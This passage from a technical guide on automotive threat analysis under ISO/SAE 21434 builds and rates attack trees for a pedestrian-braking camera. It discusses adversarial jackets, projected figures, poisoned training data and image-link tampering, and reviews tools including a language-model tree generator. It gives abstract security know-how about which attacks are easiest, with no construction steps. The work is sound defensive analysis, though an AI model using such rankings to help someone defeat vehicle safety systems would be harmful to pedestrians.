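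Both trees were built mostly from the top down, by asking at each node what would have to be true for it to succeed. This method is good at finding combinations. For instance, M5 came from asking whether an attacker can prevent a car that needs two sensors to agree from braking by attacking only one of them, and finding it did not require a published attack on pedestrian braking.

To work upwards, the team starts with a known weakness and considers what harm it could lead to. For example, a team that only splits "hide the pedestrian" into ways of computing a pattern will not think of the reflective strips in the IIHS tests, because they involve no computed pattern. The SOTIF team's list of triggering conditions is therefore a useful source of weaknesses, as are published attacks and reports from the road.

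Working down from the root can produce leaves that are impossible in practice, while working up from the leaves limits the tree to attacks that researchers happen to have studied. It is sensible to build the tree downwards first and then assign every known weakness to a leaf. If a weakness fits nowhere, a branch is missing. A leaf with no known weakness can stay, but the team should mark it as an assumption.

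### STRIDE, CAPEC and ATLAS at the windscreen

STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced for software, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts go through the list for each part of a data-flow diagram. The list is only partly useful at the optical boundary of the example car.

| Prompt | What it suggests at the windscreen |
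|---|---|
| Spoofing | A projected, printed or cardboard person |
| Tampering | A film on the glass, and a patterned jacket only if the analyst counts the scene as data |
| Repudiation | The wearer can deny knowing what the jacket does, and the car may have saved no images |
| Information disclosure | Nothing directly, although the prompt is useful for the stored weights |
| Denial of service | A dazzling light, or a crowded picture that slows the detector |
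| Elevation of privilege | Nothing obvious |

With STRIDE's prompts, a team is most likely to miss the adversarial patch, because its wearer impersonates nobody and changes no stored or transmitted data. The team can still identify the patched jacket under "Tampering" one step later, at the object list, if it has defined that list's integrity as agreement with the scene. STRIDE also has no prompt about how long an attack lasts or whether a second sensor would detect it, so the team cannot derive steps L and R from it.

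The categories also don't include attack methods, so some teams combine them with a catalogue. CAPEC, maintained by the research organisation MITRE, contains more than 500 attack patterns, with typical steps, required skills and severity. It is most helpful for M3 and F3, where the attacker has to get into a network or a computer. MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Its techniques include building a substitute model, preparing adversarial data, gaining access to a sensor's physical surroundings and poisoning training data, so it helps with M1 and M4. It also lists testing an attack before use, which automotive teams can easily forget. A team cannot use either catalogue to determine how many frames an attack has to last in a particular car.

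*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) combines STRIDE and CAPEC in a database. The analyst classifies a threat with STRIDE, and the database returns matching CAPEC patterns, whose steps become the attack path. The feasibility and impact ratings also come from CAPEC.

They tried the method on two attacks on a headlamp system, an example from an annex of ISO/SAE 21434. For a denial-of-service attack, they got a risk value of 2, the same as the standard. For a forged signal that switches off the headlamps, they got 3, while the standard gives 4. They suggest the lower value may be more realistic, but two cases are too few to show that.

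The published scoring also has an error. Likelihood and required skill each count 1, 3 or 5 for low, medium or high, and a higher sum means a more feasible attack. An attack with a high likelihood therefore scores 6 ("possible") if it takes little skill and 10 ("likely") if it takes a lot, when the easier attack should score higher. The impact rating is a problem too, because a general catalogue cannot account for the chance that a car without headlamps hits a tree. A team could still use the database to find attack steps and do the rating itself.

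### Checking a tree formally

Ebrahimi and colleagues use their tool, ThreatGet, to search a model of the vehicle for weaknesses. The tool starts from requirements such as "every wireless interface checks who is connecting". The negation of this requirement is "at least one wireless interface does not check who is connecting", so the tool only has to find one such interface. The analyst arranges the negated requirements in a tree and replaces each entry point with that entry point's own tree. The software then lists every path from the outside to the asset.

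They applied the method to SPIDER, a robot vehicle for testing driving functions. Its Wi-Fi and vehicle-to-everything radio interfaces have eight possible weaknesses between them and its gateway has five, which gives 40 paths to the gateway. For the main controller behind it, the paper reports 200 paths. Three of the controller's weaknesses require the gateway and account for 120 of these. The other 80 are for a fourth weakness, and come from multiplying the 40 gateway paths by two sensor paths. But according to the text, the attacker can use either the gateway or the sensors for this weakness, so the paths should be added, which gives 42 for this weakness and 162 in total. AND and OR are easy to mix up, and counting the paths by hand is a simple way to catch the mistake.

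A match shows that the model contains a dangerous combination, but a model with no match may still contain one that the written rules don't cover. One rule in the paper flags a lidar sensor that has no redundant partner. A similar rule for cameras would flag variant A and pass variant B, whatever fusion rule B uses. For this check to be useful here, the model would need to include the fusion rule as a property. The tool also ignores the order of steps, although the trees can express it.

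The evaluation on SPIDER covers only remote attacks. It shows that the method can be applied to a real vehicle, but does not measure how many threats the method misses or compare its results with those of human analysts.

### Letting a language model draw the tree

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further with DefenseWeaver, which also generates the steps. The user describes the components, including their software versions and interfaces, and specifies the attacker's entry points and target. The software finds every loop-free route from the entry points to the target. A language model then works in three roles. The first writes a small tree for each component on the route, the second joins these trees and triggers a rewrite if they don't fit, and the third rates the result.

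The attacks DefenseWeaver proposes depend on component details. It proposed different attacks for two cars with the same route from the infotainment system through the gateway to the door controls, because their gateways had different software and debugging ports. Across four vehicle projects, Yang and colleagues report 11 attack paths confirmed by penetration tests. However, two of the 11 descriptions end with testers connecting to a debugging port but failing to read the protected firmware, so those tests confirmed only that the port was accessible.

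Seven experts also drew attack trees for the four vehicle components, a drone and a ship's chart display. They then scored each other's trees and DefenseWeaver's on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Absence of redundancy | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

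The text claims scores equal to or better than the experts' in every category, but the experts' trees were slightly less redundant. More importantly, no category measures which attacks a tree leaves out. A path gets the top score for detail by naming an example, such as a numbered software vulnerability, but an attack that uses a patterned jacket has no such number.

For the example car, the tool would produce M1 only if the user entered the scene as an entry point. Given that entry point, it could probably produce useful results. In the drone study, it generated an attack already known from the literature, which uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the motion sensor and blur the camera's images. Users can also exclude whole classes of attack, and a team that excludes "physical attacks" to keep the tree small might also remove the jacket.

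Other tools rely on records of past problems. *GARAGE* (2026) uses language models to build attack graphs from 12,786 published software vulnerabilities and 140 documents on security events, and a person checks the results. These records are a good basis for M3 but probably a weak one for M1. *STAF* (2025) addresses the next stage, turning a finished tree into security tests, and describes this work as still largely manual.

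### Faults to look for in a review

The most common fault is a leaf that is too vague to rate, such as "fool the camera". One assessor will think of reflective clothing from a shop and another of months of machine-learning work, so they will correctly rate two different attacks. Two people can test a leaf by separately writing down what the attacker does, with what equipment and for how long. If they describe different jobs, the leaf should be split. Yang and colleagues allow only one operation per attack step for the same reason.

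Attack trees for neural networks also tend to end at the detector's first mistake. A reviewer can follow each path up to the root and look for a step that specifies a distance or a number of frames. A path without such a step will look more feasible than it is.

Duplicated branches make the tree harder to update. If W appears in three places and the supplier starts encrypting the weights, somebody has to find and change all three. Unger and colleagues avoid this by letting one node have several parents, which turns the tree into a graph. In a railway project, they drew 21 such graphs with more than 900 nodes, although they still repeated some nodes where long connecting lines made a graph hard to read. A reviewer can test for duplicates by changing the rating of one step and checking that every branch that uses it changes too. This works for W, I and N, which are the same job wherever they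 occur. L needs its own rating in each branch, because making a jacket work throughout the approach is a different job from keeping a light on the lens.

Many trees begin at the diagnostic port. The headlamp example in Marques and colleagues includes a camera that detects oncoming cars and dims the lights, but its attack paths begin with Bluetooth or a device in the diagnostic connector, even for the scenario in which the lights stay dimmed. Someone could perhaps keep them dimmed for a while by shining a suitable lamp at the camera, without touching the car's electronics. The example comes from the standard's annex, so teams may well copy its structure. A reviewer can check for this by listing the trust boundaries from the item definition and noting which leaves cross each one. Any boundary without a leaf needs either a new branch or a written reason why nobody could attack the car there.

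## Rating how feasible each attack is

A feasibility rating covers a whole attack path, from the first preparations to the effect on the car. Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example rating methods. The first is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, the second also includes a few questions about how hard the weakness is to exploit, and the third adds up the effort the attack requires.

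### Rating by access

The attack-vector method is the quickest. The analyst chooses one of four labels for the attacker's access, and the label fixes the rating.

| Attack vector | Rating | CVSS weight | Highest CVSS exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 0.85 | 3.89 |
| Adjacent | Medium | 0.62 | 2.84 |
| Local | Low | 0.55 | 2.52 |
| Physical | Very low | 0.20 | 0.91 |

The last two columns belong to the second method, which uses the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its formula is

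*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*,

where *V* is the weight of the attack vector, *C* stands for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs, and *U* for whether another person has to do something. An easy attack that needs no privileges and no help has *C* = 0.77 and *P* = *U* = 0.85. A value of *E* up to 1.05 means very low feasibility. A physical attack can never exceed 0.91, which is why Breier and Hou always got "very low" for such attacks with both methods.

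None of the CVSS labels fits attacks through the camera's view. "Physical" means that the attacker touches or manipulates the vulnerable component, which someone wearing a patterned jacket does not do. "Adjacent" refers to a nearby network, and "local" to someone who can already use the system or trick its user. An analyst who stretches "adjacent" to cover light would rate the jacket attack's feasibility as medium, while one who chooses "physical" because the attacker has to be there in person would rate it as very low.

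CVSS does not resolve this. If the jacket is a complex attack (*C* = 0.44) that needs no privileges and no help, *E* is 1.62 when the attack vector is labelled adjacent and 0.52 when it is labelled physical. Only the second value falls within the range for very low feasibility, so the rating depends on a choice between labels that were not designed for cameras.

### Rating by effort

The attack-potential method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The analyst scores the attack on five factors and adds up the scores.

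| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

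| Sum | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

These are the standard's example values as Breier and Hou reproduce them. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) partly confirms them. It assigns the same points to eight of the levels, and its totals of 8 (high feasibility) and 21 (low feasibility) fit the bands.

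Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack. Knowledge of the item means information about the product itself, such as design documents, while expertise means general skill. The window of opportunity is how much access to the target the attack requires, and under what conditions.

The scale is very uneven. Elapsed time jumps from 4 points to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. Since the high band ends at 13, no attack that takes longer than a month can have high feasibility, however simple it is otherwise. If it also needs one expert, the sum is at least 23, which falls in the low band. The very low band starts at 25, although the highest possible sum is 57. The rating of many attacks therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker needs three weeks or six, which an assessor can rarely judge with confidence.

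### Four paths for the example car

These ratings apply the method to four paths from the example trees, in variant A. Three of the paths lead to missed braking, and the fourth, the projected figure, leads to false braking. The scores are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pattern, computed on the maker's model | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 35 | Very low |
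| Worn pattern, computed on public models | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Projected figure | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |
| Tampering with the image link | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 31 | Very low |

To compute a pattern on the maker's model, the attacker first has to obtain the detector's weights. Doing this and then computing, printing and testing the pattern probably takes more than a month. The work needs an expert in machine learning. The weights are confidential, and reading them out of a control unit takes specialised tools. The window of opportunity is rated easy because anyone can wear a jacket near a road.

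An attacker can compute the pattern on free public detectors instead of the confidential one, which removes the points for knowledge and for read-out tools. An expert with an ordinary graphics processor could compute and print a pattern within a month, but it is much less certain that a month is enough to make it work on this car.

*Projected figure.* A projector is standard equipment, and a proficient attacker can set it up within a week. The window of opportunity is moderate because the attacker needs darkness, a suitable surface and a spot where the car seems about to hit the figure.

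To tamper with the image link, an attacker has to open somebody else's car, fit hardware to the camera's cable and leave no sign of it, so the window of opportunity is difficult. The hardware also has to change the images in real time, which takes expert skill, specialised equipment and confidential details of the data format.

### Which scores decide the rating

Another team could reasonably choose different scores. This table changes the most doubtful ones and leaves the others as they were.

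| Path | Changed assumption | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's model (35, very low) | The whole job takes less than a month | 22 | Low |
| | Anyone can read the weights from a second-hand unit, so they count as public | 28 | Very low |
| | Both of these | 15 | Medium |
| | Somebody has already leaked the weights | 11 | High |
| Public models (11, high) | Moderate window | 14 | Medium |
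| | Difficult window | 20 | Low |
| | Up to six months of work | 24 | Low |
| Projected figure (8, high) | Difficult window | 14 | Medium |
| | An expert needs up to a month | 14 | Medium |
| Image link (31, very low) | Workshop access, moderate window | 25 | Very low |
| | The attacker owns the car, unlimited window | 21 | Low |
| | Public knowledge | 24 | Low |
| | Own car and public knowledge | 14 | Medium |

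The pattern from public models has the least stable rating, since changing a single factor can move it between high, medium and low. The window of opportunity is debatable because the attack only causes a collision if the right type of car comes along and its driver does not brake, and the wearer controls neither. Rating the window as moderate or difficult seems fair if the attacker has a particular victim and evening in mind, but less so if any victim at any time will do. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues, writing from within the industry, singled out this factor as one that analysts interpret in very different ways.

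The rating for the image link depends most on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou argue that the analysis should include owners who attack their own car whenever the damage affects other people, which is always the case for pedestrians. Attack feasibility does not depend on motive, so it does not matter here that an owner has little reason to hide pedestrians from the camera.

The first path's high sum, and therefore its "very low" rating, also depends partly on whether the example car's computer has an open debugging port, which the perception team may never have checked. Breier and Hou rate knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information that nobody can recover from a unit bought on the parts market. They give the read-out of a control unit through an open debugging port only 3 points in total, for a proficient person and up to one day. If the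 car's computer has such a port, obtaining the weights adds little to the effort of computing a pattern.

The rating also depends on whether the attacker is the first to develop the attack. The attack scores 35 points for a specialist who extracts the weights and computes a pattern. If the specialist publishes the pattern, a layman can print it within a week and wear it, which scores 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 points. Feasibility stays high as long as the cars run the same weights. Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou recommend rating a hardware attack for someone who copies it, unless evidence shows that every attacker must repeat the hard part. The same reasoning applies to a printed pattern, which is easier to copy than most hardware attacks.

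### Combining steps and alternatives

An assessor who rates each leaf of an attack tree separately needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the attack path that uses the manufacturer's model has four steps.

| Step | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights from a second-hand unit | 4 (four weeks) | 6 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Compute the pattern | 1 (one week) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
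| Refine and test it | 4 (four weeks) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Have the pedestrian wear it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DefenseWeaver, Yang and colleagues' tool for drawing trees with language models, takes the highest score for each factor, both for steps in sequence and at AND nodes. Unger and colleagues' risk graphs allow several rules, including the maximum, minimum, sum and product. Their worked example, which uses different factors, adds the scores at AND nodes and caps the result at the top of the scale. The next table applies the maximum and the capped sum to the four steps, along with a third rule that adds the weeks before looking up the points.

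| Rule for required steps | Combined scores | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score per factor | 4, 6, 7, 1, 4 | 22 | Low |
| Capped sum per factor | 9, 8, 7, 2, 4 | 30 | Very low |
| Durations added, highest score for the rest | 17, 6, 7, 1, 4 | 35 | Very low |

Taking the highest score makes sense for expertise, because the same expert can do two jobs, but it fails for time because the steps take nine weeks in total and the rule counts only four. Adding points doesn't work either, since two four-week jobs get 8 points in total while eight weeks get 17. An assessor who splits one step in two will also often raise the sum without making the attack harder. The third rule avoids these problems, although the team still has to check whether two steps need different specialists, in which case the path requires "multiple experts".

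The rules for alternatives are more alike. They use the easiest option, because the attacker can choose it. In the standard's example, a threat scenario takes the highest feasibility among its attack paths. At each OR node, Unger and colleagues carry up the scores of the most feasible option, and DefenseWeaver carries up the scores of the option with the lowest total.

Choosing the lowest score at each node can still miss the easiest path. Suppose the rest of a path needs a week, an expert and a moderate window of opportunity, for a total of 11 points. The attacker can complete it with either up to a month of simple work (4 points) or a day's work by an expert (6 points). DefenseWeaver's rule selects the simple work because 4 is less than 6, and the path then gets 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 14, which is medium feasibility. But the rest of the path already requires an expert, so under the same rule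 the second option adds nothing and the total stays at 11, which is high feasibility. Calculating the sum for every complete path before picking the lowest avoids this error. Branch M1 of the example tree has 28 combinations, which software can calculate instantly.

### What published analyses rated, and how

Della Monica and colleagues identified 99 threats in their TARA of emergency braking. They rated these threats by attack vector because they had no detailed architecture and knew too little about the components and likely attackers to use a finer method. That is a fair reason at an early stage, but it means their ratings contain no information about how well any component resists an attack.

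About 4% of the threats were rated critical, the highest risk level. One was radar spoofing, in which an attacker's transmitter imitates the reflections of an object; its feasibility was rated medium. The other critical threats concern the engine and transmission controllers and the wheel-speed signal, and the attacks on them mostly start at the diagnostic connector. Della Monica and colleagues classify these attacks as "adjacent", which gives them medium feasibility, but also write that the attacker needs physical access to the connector, which their own scale rates very low. The earlier analysis by Berdich and Groza rated the same entry point as highly feasible. The same connector could therefore plausibly be rated high, medium or very low.

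Their published tables include no attack that works through what the camera sees. The tables summarise threats by type, so the complete list may include one, but the camera does not appear in their table of severe safety threats either. Under their definitions, an attack using a patterned jacket would probably count as "local", which they describe as requiring physical proximity, and so receive a low feasibility rating. They rate radar spoofing as medium, although the spoofer also has to be close to the car.

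Pavlitska and colleagues include attacks on what the camera sees. They assign medium feasibility to a sticker that makes a network mistake a vehicle for empty road, because the attacker "needs physical proximity". A crafted object in the scene is also rated medium, while poisoned training images are rated high because the authors consider them easy to inject. They give no scores for the separate factors, so readers cannot check or update the ratings.

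Medium is a defensible rating for the sticker. It fits, for instance, the example's pattern made from public models, with a moderate window of opportunity. The rating for poisoned data is harder to defend in general. If the supplier trains on an open collection to which anyone can contribute, an expert might poison the data within a month, for a total of perhaps 11 points. An attacker who spends several months getting into the supplier's own archive scores at least 17 points for time alone, which rules out a high rating.

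### A lane-keeping attack that loses 13 points

ud din and Ahmed provide a rare comparison of one attack at two levels of knowledge. Their target is a lane-keeping system, simulated with a light electric vehicle of 380 kg travelling at 20 km/h. The attacker slightly falsifies the message that reports the car's position in its lane, and the system then steers the car 1.25 metres off its intended line, although half a lane is only 0.9 metres wide.

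In the first version, the attacker has the manufacturer's design data for the vehicle and its controller. In the second, the attacker only records normal network traffic and fits a standard statistical model to it. Both versions move the car about equally far, and monitoring software rarely detects either.

| Version | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
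| With design data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
| From recorded traffic | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |

Of the 13 points, 7 come from knowledge, 3 from expertise and 3 from time. A manufacturer that relied on the secrecy of its design data would have underestimated the attack's feasibility by two bands.

The high rating depends on who the attacker is. The week covers recording and fitting, but not inventing the method. If the inventor needed up to six months, the sum would be 24 and the rating low, as in the first version. Because ud din and Ahmed have published their code, it is reasonable to rate the attack for someone who reuses their method. They also assume that the attacker can already intercept messages between the sensor and the controller. If needing that access makes the window of opportunity difficult instead of moderate, the sum is 14 and the rating medium.

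For the two pattern attacks on the example car, using public models instead of the maker's saves the attacker 24 points. However, a pattern usually loses much of its effect on a detector that its designer did not use, so the resulting jacket may do nothing. This differs from the comparison by ud din and Ahmed, who measured both versions and found the same effect.

### No factor measures how often an attack works

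This is the main gap in the method. All five factors describe what an attacker puts in, and none describes the chance of success. A jacket that defeats the car in 95% of approaches and one that defeats it in 5% get the same points if they took the same work to make. Nor do the factors cover whether the car notices the attack. In the lane-keeping study, sending random values scored 1 point and therefore had high feasibility, although one monitor flagged 99.9% of the falsified samples. (ud din and Ahmed propose to correct for this in the risk formula, not in the feasibility rating.)

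The gap can distort the rating of a whole threat scenario, because the easiest path sets that rating. Breier and Hou say that one path *dominates* another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any factor. Judged by scores alone, the pattern from public models dominates the pattern from the maker's model, with 4, 6, 0, 1 and 0 against 17, 6, 7, 1 and 4. The team could then ignore the more laborious attack, since it cannot raise the rating. But if the pattern from public models never works on this car, it causes no damage and so does not dominate the other. The team would have given the threat scenario a high rating because of a harmless attack and left the dangerous one out of the analysis.

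In the tests of traffic-sign recognition on production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car had no effect, yet each of those attacks could still have scored well under 14 points.

One can account for some of the unreliability through elapsed time, which is how Breier and Hou treat hardware attacks that only work occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker needs

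*n* = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − *p*)

attempts, rounded up, for a 90% chance of at least one success. Suppose the pattern from public models takes two weeks to prepare and the attacker can make one attempt each evening.

| Success per attempt | Attempts needed | Total time | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 18 days | 11 | High |
| 20% | 11 | 25 days | 11 | High |
| 5% | 45 | 59 days | 24 | Low |
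| 1% | 230 | 244 days | 26 | Very low |

The conversion gives a sensible order, but it suits attacks on hardware better than attacks on pedestrian detection. In one of the attacks that Breier and Hou cite, researchers made about 300,000 attempts in three days to read out the firmware of an instrument cluster. Each failure took a fraction of a second. A failed attempt with an adversarial jacket takes an evening, and a successful one may kill the wearer. A poster beside a crossing, however, keeps working after the attacker leaves. Every approaching car whose driver fails to brake is another attempt, so a low success rate gives little protection.

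Attempts with the same jacket are also not independent. If the pattern doesn't transfer to the car's detector, it will probably keep failing however many evenings the attacker tries it, so the attacker has to design a new one. The number of designs an attacker would have to try then matters more than the number of attempts, but the published studies give little idea of it.

### Possible remedies and what they cost

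The simplest remedy is to state in the attack path what the attack must achieve. The step "Refine and test the attack until it lasts on an open road" in the example tree does this, so an assessor who rates it properly has to count the time spent on failed designs. The estimate is still a guess until somebody has tried the attack, and with a threshold at one month, that guess can decide the whole rating.

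A stricter option is Breier and Hou's rule that a hardware step gets no credit for resistance without evidence. In their example, extracting keys from a security chip scores 27 points (very low feasibility) with the chip supplier's summary of its security evaluation and 8 points (high) without it. The evidence they require depends on the possible damage. For a secret that many vehicles share and a harm of at least "major", they require test results from hardware and software representative of production. The example detector's weights meet both conditions, so a supplier's statement that the weights are encrypted would not be enough to keep the first path at very low.

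The drawback is that ratings rise when tests are missing, and at the start of a project nearly all of them are. The team then has to pay for evaluations or treat risks that may not exist. Breier and Hou also have not measured whether their rules make different analysts agree more often. They say that sensor spoofing and electromagnetic interference need their own interpretation of feasibility, so Breier and Hou's reference scores do not carry over to attacks that use jackets or projectors. Each manufacturer would have to set its own scores for these attacks, and the scores might differ between manufacturers.

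For attacks through the camera's view, the corresponding evidence comes from testing the vehicle. As calculated earlier, a team needs 59 runs without a success to claim that an attack works less than 5% of the time. The claim covers only one pattern at one speed in one kind of light, and a software update may invalidate it. Such tests are worth the money mainly where the result could change the feasibility band. For the projected figure, a window of opportunity rated "difficult" would be enough to move the feasibility rating to medium, so it makes sense to first survey how many places along real roads would suit the attack, which doesn't require a test track.

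Smart card evaluators give each attack two ratings, one for developing and demonstrating it and one for repeating it elsewhere. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, but a team can add it. The pattern from the maker's model would then get 35 points for the first attacker and 2 for a follower, and readers would see that the higher rating holds only until somebody publishes the pattern. Rating each attack twice roughly doubles the work, and the team still has to decide which rating goes into the risk value.

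The team can also report a range. For the pattern from public models, this would be "low to high, depending on preparation time and window of opportunity", with a note that its effect on the car's braking is unknown. A range is less convenient than a single rating, and managers may pick the end they prefer. But they can also see from it that one trial on the actual car, whether the attack succeeds or fails, would be more useful than further discussion of the scores.

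## Calculating risk and deciding what to do about it

The team now combines the impact of each damage scenario with the feasibility of the attack that leads to it to get a risk value from 1 to 5. Annex H of ISO/SAE 21434 contains two example methods, a matrix and a formula, which appear to give different results in one case that affects the example car.

### The matrix and the formula

The matrix is Table H.8 of the standard. Unger and colleagues reproduce the sixteen values below, and *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) gives the same ones.

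| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F*,

where *I* and *F* are numbers for impact and feasibility from Table H.10. The results that ud din and Ahmed calculate with it imply that *I* × *F* is 4 for severe impact with high feasibility, 2 for severe impact with low feasibility, and 0 for negligible impact. The values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the four levels of each scale fit all three results, and they give the following risk values.

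| Feasibility | Severe impact (2) | Major (1.5) | Moderate (1) | Negligible (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (2) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium (1.5) | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Low (1) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the team rounds down, the formula gives the same values as the matrix in 15 of the 16 cells. If it rounds halves up, two more cells differ, so the report should state the rounding rule.

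The remaining difference is for severe harm with very low feasibility, which the matrix rates 2 and the formula rates 1. The formula multiplies the impact by zero when feasibility is very low, so a fatal collision gets the same value as negligible harm. If "very low" had a value of 0.5 instead, the formula, rounded down, would reproduce the whole matrix. A team that wants to use the formula should therefore first check this value in its own copy of Table H.10. The example uses the matrix.

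Merola and colleagues criticise such coarse scales because very different inputs can produce the same output. They replace the fixed bands with overlapping ones, so that a score near a boundary counts partly towards both. This helps with borderline scores but not with the patterned jacket, whose CVSS exploitability was 1.62 or 0.52, depending on the label for the attacker's access. Neither value lies in an overlap. Their impact rating is also questionable because it averages injury severity with how hard the event is to control, so an uncontrollable event that injures nobody scores 1.5 out of 3.

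### Risk values for the example car

This table uses the four attack paths rated so far, for variant A. Impact means safety impact, except in the last row.

| | Damage scenario | Threat scenario | Easiest rated path | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car hits a pedestrian at 40 or 60 km/h without braking | Someone changes the scene so that the object list omits the pedestrian | Worn pattern, computed on public models | Severe | High | 5 |
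| 2 | As in row 1 | Someone copies the detector's weights and uses them to hide the pedestrian | Worn pattern, computed on the maker's model | Severe | Very low | 2 |
| 3 | As in row 1 | Someone falsifies the image stream inside the car | Tampering with the image link | Severe | Very low | 2 |
| 4 | The car brakes late from 60 km/h and hits a pedestrian at 28 km/h | As in row 1 | As in row 1 | Major | High | 4 |
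| 5 | The car brakes for nobody and the vehicle behind runs into it | Someone makes the camera see a person who is not there | Projected figure | Major | High | 4 |
| 6 | After repeated false braking, the driver switches AEB off | As in row 5, several times with the same driver | Projected figure | Major (operational) | Medium | 3 |

Row 6 has a lower feasibility than row 5 because the attacker has to reach the same driver repeatedly, which makes the window of opportunity difficult. The other impact categories get their own risk values. For the 40 km/h collision in row 1, these are 4 for financial, 3 for operational and 1 for privacy impact. A complete table would also need rows for forged brake requests, poisoned training data and the other branches of the attack trees.

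The risk value of 5 in row 1 is the least certain. Other reasonable assumptions about preparation time and the window of opportunity would lower the feasibility to medium or low and the risk to 4 or 3. If tests showed that patterns from public models never work on this car, the only rated path left would be the one that uses the maker's model, and the risk would be 2. But the team should rate reflective clothing before it relies on a risk value of 2. Anyone can buy reflective clothing, so it could keep the risk at 5 if the example car reacts to it as badly as the Honda did in the IIHS tests.

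### What the easiest path hides

A threat scenario takes the feasibility rating of its easiest attack path, because the attacker can choose that path. Making a harder path more difficult does not reduce the risk while the easiest one remains open.

But the rule does not account for the number of easy paths. Suppose that reflective clothing and patterns from public models both defeat the example car. If the manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise people in reflective strips, the risk value stays at 5 because the patterns still work. A manager looking only at that number might conclude that the retraining was useless, although the benefit to road workers alone would justify it. It helps to record how many paths share the highest rating and what the rating would be without them.

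Breier and Hou partly address this problem by distinguishing two kinds of dominance between paths. Dominance is *remediable* if a control within the item can remove the easier path or make it harder, and *inherent* if none can. In the remediable case, the team treats the easier path first and then rates the other one again. Reflective clothing might dominate the computed pattern in this way at night, but it would not by day, when the strips have no headlights to reflect and so don't cause the same damage.

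The risk value also does not account for how many cars one attack can affect. Rows 2 and 3 both have a value of 2, but hardware on an image cable affects one car, while a copy of the weights helps an attacker target every car with that software. Breier and Hou call this difference *leverage*. They leave the risk value unchanged and use leverage to decide how much evidence a feasibility rating needs. When the harm is severe, a supplier's evaluation summary is normally enough for an attack that affects one car, but not for one that affects many.

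Row 2 is also less stable than row 3, because its value jumps from 2 to 5 for the whole fleet once somebody publishes a working pattern. A column for the number of vehicles at risk would show managers why the two rows deserve different amounts of attention.

### Adjusting the risk for detection

Neither the matrix nor the formula considers whether the car would notice the attack. To change this, ud din and Ahmed add a third factor:

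*R*det = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*.

*E* stands for evasion. They ran several monitors on the car's network during each attack and measured the share of falsified samples each one flagged. *E* is 1 minus the best monitor's share. If that monitor flags every falsified sample, *E* is 0 and the risk falls to 1. The table shows their results for six attacks on the lane-keeping system, all with severe impact.

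| Attack | Risk from the matrix | Flagged by the best monitor | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviations, learned from recorded traffic | 5 | 2.4% | 4.91 |
| Small deviations, calculated from design data | 3 | 2.2% | 2.96 |
| Repeating the last value | 5 | 66.2% | 2.35 |
| Replaying old messages | 5 | 79.2% | 1.83 |
| Random values | 5 | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| Withholding messages | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

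The adjustment separates five attacks that the matrix rates equally. But the car left its lane in all six cases. It ended up almost 25 metres off its intended line with random values and about one metre off with withheld messages. An adjusted value near 1 is therefore justified only if an alarm triggers a response that keeps the car in its lane, and the study does not test such a response. Each monitor also flagged about 1% of normal samples. At one sample per millisecond, that is about ten false alarms a second, so the car could not react to every alarm.

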